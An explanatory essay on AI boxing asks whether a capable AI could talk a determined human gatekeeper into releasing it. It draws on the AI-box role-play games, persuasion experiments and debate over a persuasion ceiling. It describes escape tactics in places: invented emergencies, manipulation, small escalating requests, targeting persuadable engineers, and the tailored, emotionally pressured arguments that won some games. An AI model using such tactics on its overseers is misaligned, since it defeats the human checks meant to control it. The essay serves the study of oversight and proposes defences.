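# Could a capable AI talk a determined human gatekeeper into granting anything?

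## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Many plans for controlling AI systems require a person to approve certain actions, such as accessing the internet, using laboratory equipment or changing the system's own software. These plans work only if the person refuses when they should. Since at least the early 1990s, some writers have doubted that the person would, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI could persuade them to approve.

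Suppose a company runs an AI system on a closed network, where it searches a power grid's control software for faults. One engineer on each shift is authorized to connect that network to the internet. Tonight's engineer decided long ago never to do so while the system is running, and knows that it may argue for a connection. The system then requests one. According to its message, a fault will black out a city within hours, and the repair depends on a database that the system can reach only online. The engineer cannot quickly check either claim. The city may lose power if the engineer refuses, but the system may have invented the fault, in which case approving the request could release it.

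The isolated network, the logs and the locked server room protect the company only as long as this engineer says no. Any plan that reserves a decision for humans depends on the few people with the authority to make that decision.

### Gatekeepers and false grants

A *gatekeeper* is a person whose consent an AI system needs before it may do or receive something, and who has both the authority and the physical means to grant it. In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published rules for a role-play in which one person, playing a confined AI, argues for release. The rules give the gatekeeper sole power over the decision. A real AI might also get out by persuading someone without that authority, such as a night janitor with a phone, but Yudkowsky treated that as a separate question.

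A *determined gatekeeper* has resolved in advance to refuse a certain kind of request and knows that the AI may try to change their mind. The engineer above is determined to refuse internet connections but may be quite open to requests for a larger disk.

*Sign-off* is a person's formal approval of a proposed action, which allows it to go ahead. It is different from agreement, because a person may sign out of tiredness without being convinced, or be convinced and still decline to sign.

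A *false grant* is the approval of a request that the gatekeeper would have refused with full and correct information. If the fault in the power grid is real and the connection harmless, the engineer who approves it has broken a resolution but has not made a false grant, so changing one's mind is not in itself a failure. A false grant can also occur without dishonesty. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who is persuaded by good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

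Ethicists who write about consent usually consider how it was obtained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. By that standard, if an AI frightens an engineer into approving a harmless request, the engineer has not validly consented, even though a fully informed engineer would also have approved it.

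### Where the worry comes from

The worry grew out of proposals to confine an AI and consult it through a narrow channel. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that people could hold superhuman machines within rules or physical confinement and use their results safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. While a master spends one minute on a message, the prisoner has nearly two years to plan the next. Vinge had little doubt that, over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally brought freedom. The masters need never agree to a release. They make a false grant by following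 advice whose effect they fail to see. Yudkowsky's games posed a harder task, because the AI won only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily let it out. By 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, "boxing" was one of several proposed ways to limit an AI's abilities. A summary published by IEET, an institute for technology ethics, lists it with incentive design, stunting and tripwires. Bostrom expected a superintelligent AI to get out of its box eventually, since "human beings are not secure systems", a line quoted in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* Closing the channel altogether is hardly a remedy, because people can't use the answers of a system they can't observe.

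### Persuasion and its neighbours

*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communication, without force or payment. It includes both honest argument and *manipulation*, which deceives people or bypasses their judgement instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. The table applies these terms, and two that fall outside persuasion, to the engineer's case.

| Form of influence | How it works | What the AI might do to get its connection |
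|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offers facts and reasons that the gatekeeper can check and reject | Show the faulty code and a test that makes it fail |
| Manipulation | Gets round the gatekeeper's judgement | Send a reminder every two minutes that a children's hospital is on the grid, until the engineer is too anxious to read the code |
| Deception (a kind of manipulation) | Plants a false belief | Report a fault that does not exist |
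| Coercion | Threatens a harm that the gatekeeper cannot reasonably be expected to accept | Threaten to publish the engineer's medical records |
| Bribery | Pays the gatekeeper | Offer to move money into the engineer's account |

The disputed question is whether words alone could persuade the gatekeeper, so it excludes coercion and bribery, though both are real dangers. Yudkowsky's rules barred the person playing the AI from paying the gatekeeper to give in or sending hired thugs. Some promises are hard to classify. A promise that release would lead to a cure for cancer is a claim about consequences, which a gatekeeper can at least try to assess. But if the AI promises to cure the gatekeeper's own child only if the gatekeeper agrees, that looks much more like a bribe.

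Writers use "persuasion" in different ways. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reserves the word for giving people reasons they can inspect, and treats manipulation as something quite different. El-Sayed and colleagues count manipulation as one kind of persuasion, as do Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a set of experiments from the AI developer Google DeepMind. The broader usage suits the gatekeeper's problem better, since an AI trying hard enough to get a yes would have no reason to limit itself to honest argument.

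Philosophers have not settled what manipulation is. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) describes it in relation to the neighbouring concepts of rational persuasion, deception and coercion. Most accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey explain it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. The disagreement has some practical importance here. If manipulation had to be hidden, as Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold, a gatekeeper who already knows the AI's goal would be partly protected. But nagging and guilt trips can work in the open, as when a teenager openly nags for a new phone and sometimes gets it.

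Real conversations would be hard to sort even with an agreed definition. A surgeon can say that an operation has a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent fatality rate. Both are true, and some evidence suggests that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the first. An AI could describe the risk of an internet connection in the same two ways. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and describe a fitness coach who cites solid evidence on exercise while shaming the client's body. The transcript of a false grant may therefore contain no single sentence that an investigator could identify as the trick.

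### Three readings of the claim

"A capable AI could talk a gatekeeper into anything" can mean at least three things:

- *The weak claim:* some AI could persuade some gatekeepers to grant some requests.
- *The middle claim:* a given AI could persuade most gatekeepers to grant a given kind of request.
- *The strong claim:* a sufficiently capable AI could persuade any gatekeeper of anything.

One genuine success is enough to establish the weak claim. Since people often talk each other into things they had sworn not to do, it would be surprising if no AI could ever do the same. An AI could still cause trouble if only the weak claim were true. If it had only a 2 percent chance of winning any one conversation, and could hold 50 of them with different gatekeepers, its chance of persuading at least one would be about 64 percent, assuming the outcomes are independent.

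To support the middle claim, researchers need a success rate measured for the kind of request at issue, on people who resemble the actual gatekeepers, including in how determined they are.

The strong claim is different because successes cannot prove it. Even if an AI persuaded 100 out of 100 randomly chosen determined gatekeepers, the result would still be compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with about 3 in every 100 such people holding out, and it would cover only the request the AI made. Failures cannot settle the matter either. A gatekeeper who never gives way refutes the claim for one AI, but its defenders can always reply that the AI was not capable enough, because "sufficiently capable" has no fixed threshold. The case for the strong claim therefore has to rest mainly on reasoning about minds and how far others can steer them.

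Its opponents can overreach too. Yudkowsky framed the dispute as a clash between two "very strong" claims. Some people believed that a mind far beyond the human could take over a person through a text-only terminal, while others could not imagine how even such an AI would persuade them once they had made up their minds. Failing to imagine the winning words is weak evidence that there are none, particularly when the AI is assumed to be much cleverer than the person imagining them. Even if the strong claim were shown to be false, planners would still have to worry about the middle one, because a safeguard that fails with most gatekeepers is a poor safeguard even if a few people never give in.

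"Anything" needs to be defined as carefully as "any gatekeeper", because it covers both an hour's access to one more folder and an unrestricted connection to outside computers. The gatekeeper can withdraw access to the folder, but an AI with the connection could copy itself to computers beyond the gatekeeper's control. Obtaining the folder is almost no evidence that an AI could obtain the connection. Granting the connection by mistake would be far more harmful, and the gatekeeper was probably determined to refuse only that.

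Small requests can lead to large ones. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that long interactions let persuasion proceed in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps. An AI might ask for the folder, then for longer hours, then for a software update that needs a brief connection. Each request could fall just short of what the gatekeeper had resolved to refuse.

### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the available experiments measure opinions. In a typical one, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and rate it again. Ratings drift a little anyway, so researchers randomly assign other participants to a control group that does not have the conversation. If the chatbot group moves from 40 to 52 and the control group from 40 to 42, the *attitude shift* due to the chatbot is 10 points. Simon gives an average of about that size for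 what is probably the largest public study of this kind, in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models.

The result depends on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The control participants read information cards that favoured one option, as the chatbot did. The difference between the groups therefore shows what a conversation adds beyond slanted reading, which is a stricter comparison than with people who read nothing.

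Researchers report results in several units. For actions, they compare the share of people in each group who act. If 20 percent of the control group sign a petition and 26 percent of the chatbot group do, the effect is 6 percentage points. The same result can be described as a 30 percent relative increase, which sounds much larger. Simon reports that conversations beat single written messages by 41 to 52 percent, depending on the model. This is also a relative increase, so if a conversation had an effect of 10 points, a message would have an effect of about 7.

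Other studies report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average. If opinions on an issue have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 10-point shift is 0.4 standard deviations. Researchers can use this unit to compare studies that used different scales.

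A change in attitude does not show whether the persuasion was honest. Akbulut and colleagues count any change that follows the conversation, whether sound reasons or manipulative cues caused it. They tracked the cues separately and found that how often the model used them did not consistently predict how much people changed. As well as measuring opinions, they gave participants the chance after the conversation to commit in principle to an action and then to commit money.

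For a gatekeeper, the spread of the shifts matters more than their average. Suppose people approve a request once their willingness passes 50 on the scale, and everyone starts at 5. If a conversation raises everyone's willingness by 10 points, they all end at 15 and refuse. If it raises one person in nine by 90 points and doesn't move the other eight, the average shift is still 10 points, but that one person approves.

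## The argument that a gatekeeper's refusal cannot be relied on

Experiments cannot settle the strong claim, so its defenders need an argument. The best-known one comes from a short dialogue that Yudkowsky used to introduce his games in 2002. One speaker wants to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with one communications channel to its programmers. The other answers that an AI smarter than people would convince them to let it out, however good the box was. The first speaker cannot see how talk alone could do that to someone who didn't want to open the box. The second replies, "It would make you want to let it out." The first insists that people can always just say no, and the second proposes a game to find out. Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), an essay about problems that look hopeless.

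Neither text sets out the reasoning step by step. Written as premises, it comes to this:

1. For any person, there is some sequence of messages after which that person would consent.
2. A sufficiently capable AI could find that sequence.
3. The channel between the AI and the person is wide enough to deliver it.
4. The person's prior resolve to refuse does not prevent this.

Therefore a gatekeeper's refusal is not secure.

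All four premises have to hold for the same person, request and AI, so small doubts about each add up quickly. Someone who thinks the first premise is 80 percent likely, and each later one 80 percent likely given those before it, should think it only about 41 percent likely that all four hold.

### Whether the right words exist

Most people who have resolved never to do something can describe circumstances in which they would do it. The engineer at the power company might connect the network if shown conclusive proof that the fault is real and the AI is harmless. If so, a forgery that the engineer couldn't distinguish from that proof would also work, even if there were no fault. This is probably the best reason to believe the first premise. It doesn't apply to a gatekeeper who would refuse whatever the evidence, though that gatekeeper will also refuse requests that should be granted.

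Many people reject the premise because they can't think of anything that would convince them. Yudkowsky replies in the 2008 essay that such a person's brain is "running a search that hasn't yet turned up a path". How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that words exist that would convince them, and that if such words exist, five minutes' thought has a 10 percent chance of finding them. If they think for five minutes and find nothing, their estimate that such words exist should fall only to about 47 percent.

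But the 50 percent in that example is an assumption, and the failed search does not support it. Sceptics have not ruled out a winning message, but that does not show that one exists.

Physics gives the argument some support. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a mostly sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, grants that if a person is able to perform an action, there must be some brain state from which they would perform it. Experimenters have triggered seizures in rats by shining light on neurons that they had made sensitive to it. Reading, however, changes a brain only through what the reader understands, remembers and feels. Even if there is a brain state in which the engineer would approve the connection, there may be no text that would bring the engineer to it from their present state.

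Logic alone does not establish the first premise either, as Yudkowsky argued in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. For any mind that accepts an argument, however convincing, one could build an almost identical mind with a "little gray man" inside who switches its assent to dissent at the crucial moment. Whether an argument compels therefore depends on the mind that receives it, and a mind that answers every message with "no" is possible. The first premise has to be a claim about human beings in particular. Yudkowsky allowed that some sequence of arguments might compel any neurologically intact human and gave his own AI-box argument as the example, but he added a footnote saying that he was joking.

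The evidence about human beings supports a more modest premise, that people sometimes abandon deep commitments after talking to someone. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Slightly super persuasion will do*, mentions Daryl Davis, who got members of the Ku Klux Klan to leave it. Nobody has shown that all firm commitments can give way like this. A lot also depends on the request. *Levels of superpersuasion* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could compose ten words that would make him kill himself. He is very likely right, but a gatekeeper may face thousands of words in support of a request that sounds reasonable.

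### Why existing words may be impossible to find

Typing one short string will open a login protected by a random 12-character password. An attacker of unlimited intelligence with three guesses would still almost certainly fail, because nothing the attacker knows would help pick the right string from roughly 5 × 10²³ possibilities. People are much less random than passwords, since what moves one person often moves another, so the second premise depends on how much an AI can learn about a gatekeeper before it has to succeed.

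Chess programs passed the best humans partly by playing enormous numbers of practice games. An AI cannot practise on the engineer in that way, because the engineer remembers earlier attempts. One commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggested that the AI could instead simulate the engineer, try many arguments on the simulation and keep whichever work best, which would turn persuasion into an ordinary optimization problem.

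*Levels of superpersuasion* gives three reasons to doubt that anyone could precisely predict a gatekeeper's behaviour by simulating their brain. First, behaviour may be as chaotic as the weather, so small errors in the simulation would soon make the prediction wrong. Second, the simulation may take far too much computation. Third, conversation may reveal too little about how the brain works. Two computers can show identical screens while one runs Linux and the other Windows, and an attack that works on one fails on the other. The post also describes a parallel that favours the AI, which is that researchers can construct innocent-looking inputs that make a neural network produce a chosen output. This is easiest when they know the network's internal settings, though, and no AI has that knowledge of a gatekeeper's brain.

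An AI may need only a rough model of people in general to persuade a gatekeeper, and it can build one by practising on strangers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained a model to predict which replies would persuade people, then used it to choose among a chatbot's possible answers. With open-source chatbots, this increased the attitude shift by 2.3 points. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added only 0.43 points on average, and no tailoring method added more than 1 point. These methods included giving chatbots each participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and also training them on such data together with nine demographic and political facts. The results count against the idea that a few personal details make someone much easier to persuade, but an AI that had worked beside the engineer for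 a year would know far more than those chatbots did.

The AI also gets little feedback. The engineer's replies give some sense of what is working, but a wary engineer may hide any wavering, and the final decision comes only at the end. Another commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* expected superhuman ability in mathematics and programming to come long before superhuman persuasion for a similar reason. A computer can check a proof immediately, but it may take weeks to find out whether someone has truly changed course.

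Even with perfect information, a speaker may be unable to persuade a listener past a certain point, however clever the speaker is. A perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot beat a careful child, because the game leaves no room for greater skill. *About the AI-Box experiment* (2011), a critical post on LessWrong, observes that humans are far more intelligent than cats and yet could not take over a cat's mind through a terminal. The comparison is imperfect, since an engineer can follow an argument and a cat cannot, but it does show that a wide gap in intelligence is not enough by itself to control another mind.

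A test with language models points the same way. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) had Qwen models with between 1.8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) try to persuade one another. The listener's size mattered far more than the persuader's, and making the persuader bigger brought diminishing returns. Mid-sized listeners were the easiest to persuade, apparently because they could follow a complex argument but not resist it. People may not behave like small language models.

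### The dispute over a ceiling on persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best published case for such a limit in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. In their view, machines far outperform humans mainly in tasks where speed is decisive, such as chess. Many other tasks, they argue, involve so much chance that some error is "irreducible", and skilled people already perform about as well as anyone could. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

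The condition about self-interest is important. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that participants in one set of AI persuasion tests lost nothing by changing their minds, or at most gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any persuading. A gatekeeper who might lose a job or cause a disaster has much more reason to resist. They also admit that their prediction is imprecise, because they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. That uncertainty matters a lot for a gatekeeper, because an AI that can argue all night is well placed to exhaust someone's patience.

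Other researchers have also suggested that persuasion has a ceiling. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* cites influential theories of communication according to which there are hard psychological limits to how far people can change their minds. Bocconi University describes a study in which small models already matched humans at writing a single persuasive message. It refers to a known ceiling, but adds that tailored arguments or longer conversations might move it.

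The best reply comes from *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It accepts that skill at persuasion and forecasting probably has some limit, but disputes that the limit is at the human level. Talent has a long tail, so the most skilled person in a village of 100 is usually no match for the most skilled in a city of a million. Someone who had never left the village could not have predicted a Steve Jobs or a Ronald Reagan. Similarly, experts in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams of them did better still. The group adds that there is no reason to expect that evolution on the African savanna brought any such skill to its maximum.

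That last point is less convincing for persuasion than for forecasting. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* suspects that persuasiveness has long affected people's reproductive success, so evolution has improved it far more than mathematical ability. If so, humans may be closer to the limit in persuasion than in most things.

Experiments have now settled part of the dispute by showing that the best humans tested are not at the ceiling of persuasiveness, at least for changing opinions about UK policy by text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes, but the AI systems still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further. Across the first two studies,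 none of the 318 estimates of individual humans' persuasiveness exceeded the estimate for AI. The researchers also found that AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already set donations aside because people often make them voluntarily.

Their prediction about self-interest has not been settled. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) contends that events are already proving it wrong. It cites suicides linked to chatbots and a study in which a language model with personal information about its opponents usually out-argued humans in debates. The listeners in those debates had nothing to lose by being persuaded. The deaths are evidence that conversations with AI can contribute to terrible harm, but the prediction compares AI with trained human manipulators, and nobody knows how one would have fared with the same people. *The Epistemic Costs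 of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper, expects AI to become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes.

Even if AIs never became much more persuasive than humans, a gatekeeper might still give in. Human con artists already talk people into handing over their savings, and an AI only as good as the best of them could use that skill on the gatekeeper during every night shift.

### How much the channel can carry

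Engineers can affect the third premise most directly. A chess program far stronger than any human will lose to a mediocre player if it may use only half its pieces, and *Levels of superpersuasion* argues that an AI limited to 500 words would be similarly handicapped. An AI that could send only a single "yes" or "no" would have almost no means of persuading anyone. Over an open text channel, however, a gatekeeper reading at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute could take in nearly 29,000 words in the two hours that Yudkowsky recommended for a game.

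Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies. In their first study, the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers then made an AI write replies of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its opponents were debaters who had spent eight hours with a coaching tool, studying the AI that had beaten them. The unrestricted AI beat these coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the difference between the restricted AI and the debaters was zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. People talked with the restricted AI for as many turns as with the unrestricted one, so shorter conversations do not explain the drop.

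The AI's individual messages were no more persuasive than a well-coached champion debater's. Its advantage came from delivering more material faster, and a company could remove that advantage by limiting the length and speed of replies. The engineer would then face something about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, which would help but would not guarantee a refusal.

### What prior resolve changes

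The fourth premise needs stating because a gatekeeper's resolve is the obvious reason to doubt the first, even though any words that would work on everyone would also work on a determined gatekeeper. Yudkowsky invited his opponents to resolve whatever they liked, as strongly and as far in advance as they liked, and his rules let them resist with logic, illogic or a flat refusal to be convinced.

The argument against relying on resolve is that resolve is a state of mind, which messages can change. The engineer's resolution protects the company only as long as the engineer wants to stick to it. An AI could argue that tonight is an exception, or that the resolution never covered a case like this one. On the other hand, "no" is very easy to say, and someone can keep saying it after losing every argument. Yudkowsky concedes in the 2008 essay that the gatekeeper can just keep saying no. His own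 games produced both wins and losses, and he called the results anecdotal evidence.

The participants in opinion experiments who most resemble determined gatekeepers are those who initially disagree with the persuader's position. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 percent of such participants supported the position after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans. But disagreeing with a policy is much weaker than resolving to refuse a request, and these participants lost nothing by changing their minds. The same AI would probably do worse against a determined gatekeeper, though the experiment doesn't show how much worse.

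### What repeated requests do to the odds

An AI that is refused can ask again. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The gatekeeper therefore has about a 63 percent chance of giving in at least once.

Now suppose that 95 percent of gatekeepers never yield, and the other 5 percent have a 20 percent chance of yielding on each attempt. The first attempt on a randomly chosen gatekeeper still succeeds 1 percent of the time (5 percent of 20 percent), but asking the same person again helps only if that person is one of the 5 percent.

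| Attempts on one gatekeeper | Everyone has a 1% chance of yielding each time | 95% never yield; 5% have a 20% chance each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 26% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% |
| 300 | 95% | 5% |

Everyone in the first population has the same chance of yielding on each attempt, so nearly all of them eventually yield if the attempts continue. The second population includes people who never yield, and further attempts soon become much less likely to work. A gatekeeper there who has refused ten times has only about a 0.1 percent chance of yielding on the next attempt, because they are probably one of those people. An experiment that gave each gatekeeper a single conversation would find that 1 percent yielded in both populations, so telling the two apart requires repeated attempts on the same people.

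Real gatekeepers are unlikely to fit either pattern exactly. Repeated attempts on the same person are not independent, because the AI may learn from each refusal and the engineer may grow tired or more suspicious.

An AI that can choose among gatekeepers regains much of what it loses in the second population. If it could approach a new, randomly chosen person after every refusal, it would again have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A company with 20 engineers drawn from that population has a 64 percent chance of employing at least one who can be persuaded. An AI that could identify persuadable engineers, perhaps from months of ordinary messages, would succeed on its first attempt about 13 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. *Slightly super persuasion will do* describes a similar "portfolio approach" in which an AI seeking political power through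 human allies tries many people and concentrates on those with whom it makes progress.

The first premise is false in this second population, because 19 people in 20 would never grant the request. Refusal could still fail as a safeguard if the AI is allowed to keep asking all 20 engineers. The company can reduce the danger by limiting the total number of requests across all shifts, even if it doesn't know which population its staff resemble. If the AI had three attempts at one gatekeeper, it would succeed about 3 percent of the time in the first population and 2.4 percent in the second.

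## What the AI-box role-play games show

Since 2002, a small number of people have tested the argument on one another in a role-play that Yudkowsky devised. One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, and they talk by text until the gatekeeper releases the AI or time runs out. These games are closer to a real gatekeeper's situation than the opinion experiments are, because most of the players acting as gatekeeper resolved beforehand to refuse one particular request, and all of them knew that the other player would try to change their minds.

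In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) described two such games, both of which he had won as the AI, and proposed rules for more. He was writing to SL4, a mailing list about advanced future technology. When a reader called the idea ridiculous, Yudkowsky replied that the games were meant to prove wrong people who couldn't imagine an AI convincing them against their will.

### The rules

In the first two games, the players agreed only to talk for at least two hours and to keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol afterwards. He reports that he voluntarily followed the AI player's rules in both games, and wishes he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules in time. The table lists the main rules and which side each one helps, compared with a real AI asking a real gatekeeper for release.

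| Rule | Side it helps |
|---|---|
| The players talk by text for an agreed minimum time, normally two hours or more. The game may run longer if the gatekeeper is willing to keep talking. | Gatekeeper: a real AI could argue for months |
| The gatekeeper must keep talking until the minimum time is up, and may not threaten to destroy the AI for arguing. | AI: a real gatekeeper could walk away |
| The AI player may not offer or threaten anything in the real world, apart from the agreed stake. | Gatekeeper |
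| Release must be knowing and voluntary. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count, and neither does obtaining a dangerous blueprint or a limited internet connection. | Gatekeeper: a real AI could escape by trickery |
| The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. | Gatekeeper |
| The gatekeeper decides alone, without consulting real friends or a committee. | AI |
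| The AI player supplies the AI's history and the results of any test, and can declare that any delay has passed. | AI |
| The AI player may lie. | Neither: a real AI could lie too |
| The gatekeeper settles disputes about the rules, and must personally announce any release. | Gatekeeper |
| Neither player reveals anything except the outcome, unless both agree. | AI: later gatekeepers cannot study what worked |

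The rule about tests and delays has the largest effect. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply "here it is", and both must treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has gone by. The power company's engineer could run the code the AI calls faulty, but a gatekeeper in the game cannot learn anything the AI player wants to hide. The protocol still expressly allows the gatekeeper to answer, "I don't care how you were built, I'm not letting you out."

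This rule also makes a release hard to interpret. Whether a release is a false grant depends on the facts, and the AI player invents them. If the AI player says that superb engineers built the AI with extraordinary care, letting it out may be the right decision within the story. A player called Alexei noticed this before a game in 2013 and insisted that the gatekeeper decide the facts instead.

Yudkowsky told the mailing list that ordinary role-play should give both sides a chance of winning, but his game didn't have to. If the AI player had turned out to have no chance, that would have been a valid answer to his question.

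### The known results

Most of the first-hand reports are posts on LessWrong, often written under pseudonyms. In September 2013, Tuxedage described a win as the AI and a win as the gatekeeper, then reported two defeats as the AI later that month. Of the AI wins below, only the one in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) has a published log. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) is a losing gatekeeper's account, and *gatekeeper victory ai box reflection* (Double) is a losing AI player's account.

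| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Release |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Release |
| By 2008 (three games) | Yudkowsky | People who offered large sums | Thousands of dollars | One release, two refusals |
| Early 2013 | Tuxedage | Leotal, also called MixedNuts | Not stated | Refusal |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | None mentioned | AI player conceded after 80 minutes |
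| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 more for a release | Release |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 more for a release | Refusal |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Same as against Alexei | Refusal after 5 hours |
| Later in 2013 | Tuxedage | DEA7TH | Not stated | Release |
| Later in 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Not stated | Release |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None | Release |
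| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | Release after about 4 hours |
| Not stated | Double | DaemonicSigil | None | AI player forfeited |

The AI player won 8 of these 15 games. Tuxedage's own final tally was three wins and three losses. That matches the six games Tuxedage played as the AI, if the win over DEA7TH was Tuxedage's. Someone announced that win in a comment under *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*.

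The list is incomplete. The same comments mention another AI victory, by a LessWrong member who later deleted their account, and many more wins for gatekeepers. SoundLogic had won every earlier game as gatekeeper. One commenter had seen at least four or five openly published logs, and the gatekeeper refused in all of them. Before the later wins, Tuxedage knew of only two people who had won as the AI, out of "many many" games, and considered an AI victory the exception.

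People also credit Justin Corwin, a member of the SL4 list, with a long run of games, but no first-hand record of them has turned up. A commenter under Tuxedage's post vaguely remembered a series like that, without naming the player. In this account, which the commenter called "extremely fallible", the gatekeepers probably came from outside the LessWrong community, and all but one released the AI. The exception was a fundamentalist Christian who thought artificial intelligence immoral and would not discuss it beyond a certain point. This recollection is very weak evidence, but a documented series of that kind would be the most valuable evidence the games could offer, because it would cover many people whose thinking had not been shaped by the same arguments.

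### How players won and lost

Players who won as the AI say it took hard work, and none claims to have found a single irresistible argument. Yudkowsky's only hint, in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, is that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way". Tuxedage spent hours preparing for SoundLogic, studied SoundLogic's opinions and personality, and tailored a large share of the arguments to them. Emotional pressure mattered at least as much as logic. So did speed, because a gatekeeper who has to keep answering has little time to think.

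Tailoring can also go wrong. Tuxedage expected to beat Alexei easily, partly because they already knew each other, and put the chance of winning at 90 percent before Alexei changed the rules. Tuxedage then misread Alexei's personality and lost. The anonymous gatekeeper in the next game had read Tuxedage's earlier posts, prepared for that style of play and used some deception in return. The gatekeeper still came close to giving in, and thought there would have been a large chance of losing if Tuxedage had not already published so much about the games. Knowing the opponent's methods seems to have helped, though this is one person's judgement of one game.

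When asked afterwards whether the release had been the right decision, SoundLogic wrote in the comments under Tuxedage's post that, after a fair bit of thought, it had not. The willingness to release the AI had lasted quite a while, and SoundLogic suggested that the conversation had induced a kind of phase. This is probably the closest the reports come to a false grant. It also suggests that a real delay might have prevented the release, but the rules allow only an imaginary one.

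In at least two games, the gatekeeper released the AI after the point when they could have stopped and won. Pinkgothic, playing the AI, agreed with Tarwedge that the AI would lose if it was still in the box after two and a half hours. Tarwedge forgot to check the clock and released it after two hours and 32 minutes. Datawitch could have ended the game after two hours but played for about two more. When a commenter asked whether this made Datawitch the winner, Datawitch agreed that continuing had been a strategic mistake, but said the whole point of a persuasion game is whether the gatekeeper still wants to win by then. A company could reduce this risk by having software end the conversation on time, even if the gatekeeper wants to continue.

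### Whether the reported wins can be trusted

The secrecy rule makes every other doubt about the games harder to settle. Yudkowsky defended it in July 2002 by saying that people who read a transcript would claim the winning argument wouldn't have worked on them. His concern was reasonable, because an argument chosen for one gatekeeper may look weak to someone else. Privacy also changes what people are willing to say. Datawitch kept the 2024 conversation secret because that was the default rule, but still supported the rule afterwards. Datawitch had written many things that weren't meant for publication, and thought the conversation would have gone differently if the players hadn't expected privacy.

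But secrecy also prevents readers from checking whether the gatekeeper agreed to release the AI or only to report a release. A commenter on Datawitch's post pointed out that an AI player could secretly pay the gatekeeper, or persuade them that a reported escape would make people take AI safety more seriously. The second possibility is plausible because many players cared about AI safety. Yudkowsky had partly answered this objection in 2002, saying that the AI player cannot cheat without the gatekeeper's consent and that obtaining that consent "shows something in itself". That is true, but persuading someone to mislead a mailing list for a good cause is much easier than persuading them to release something they believe could kill people.

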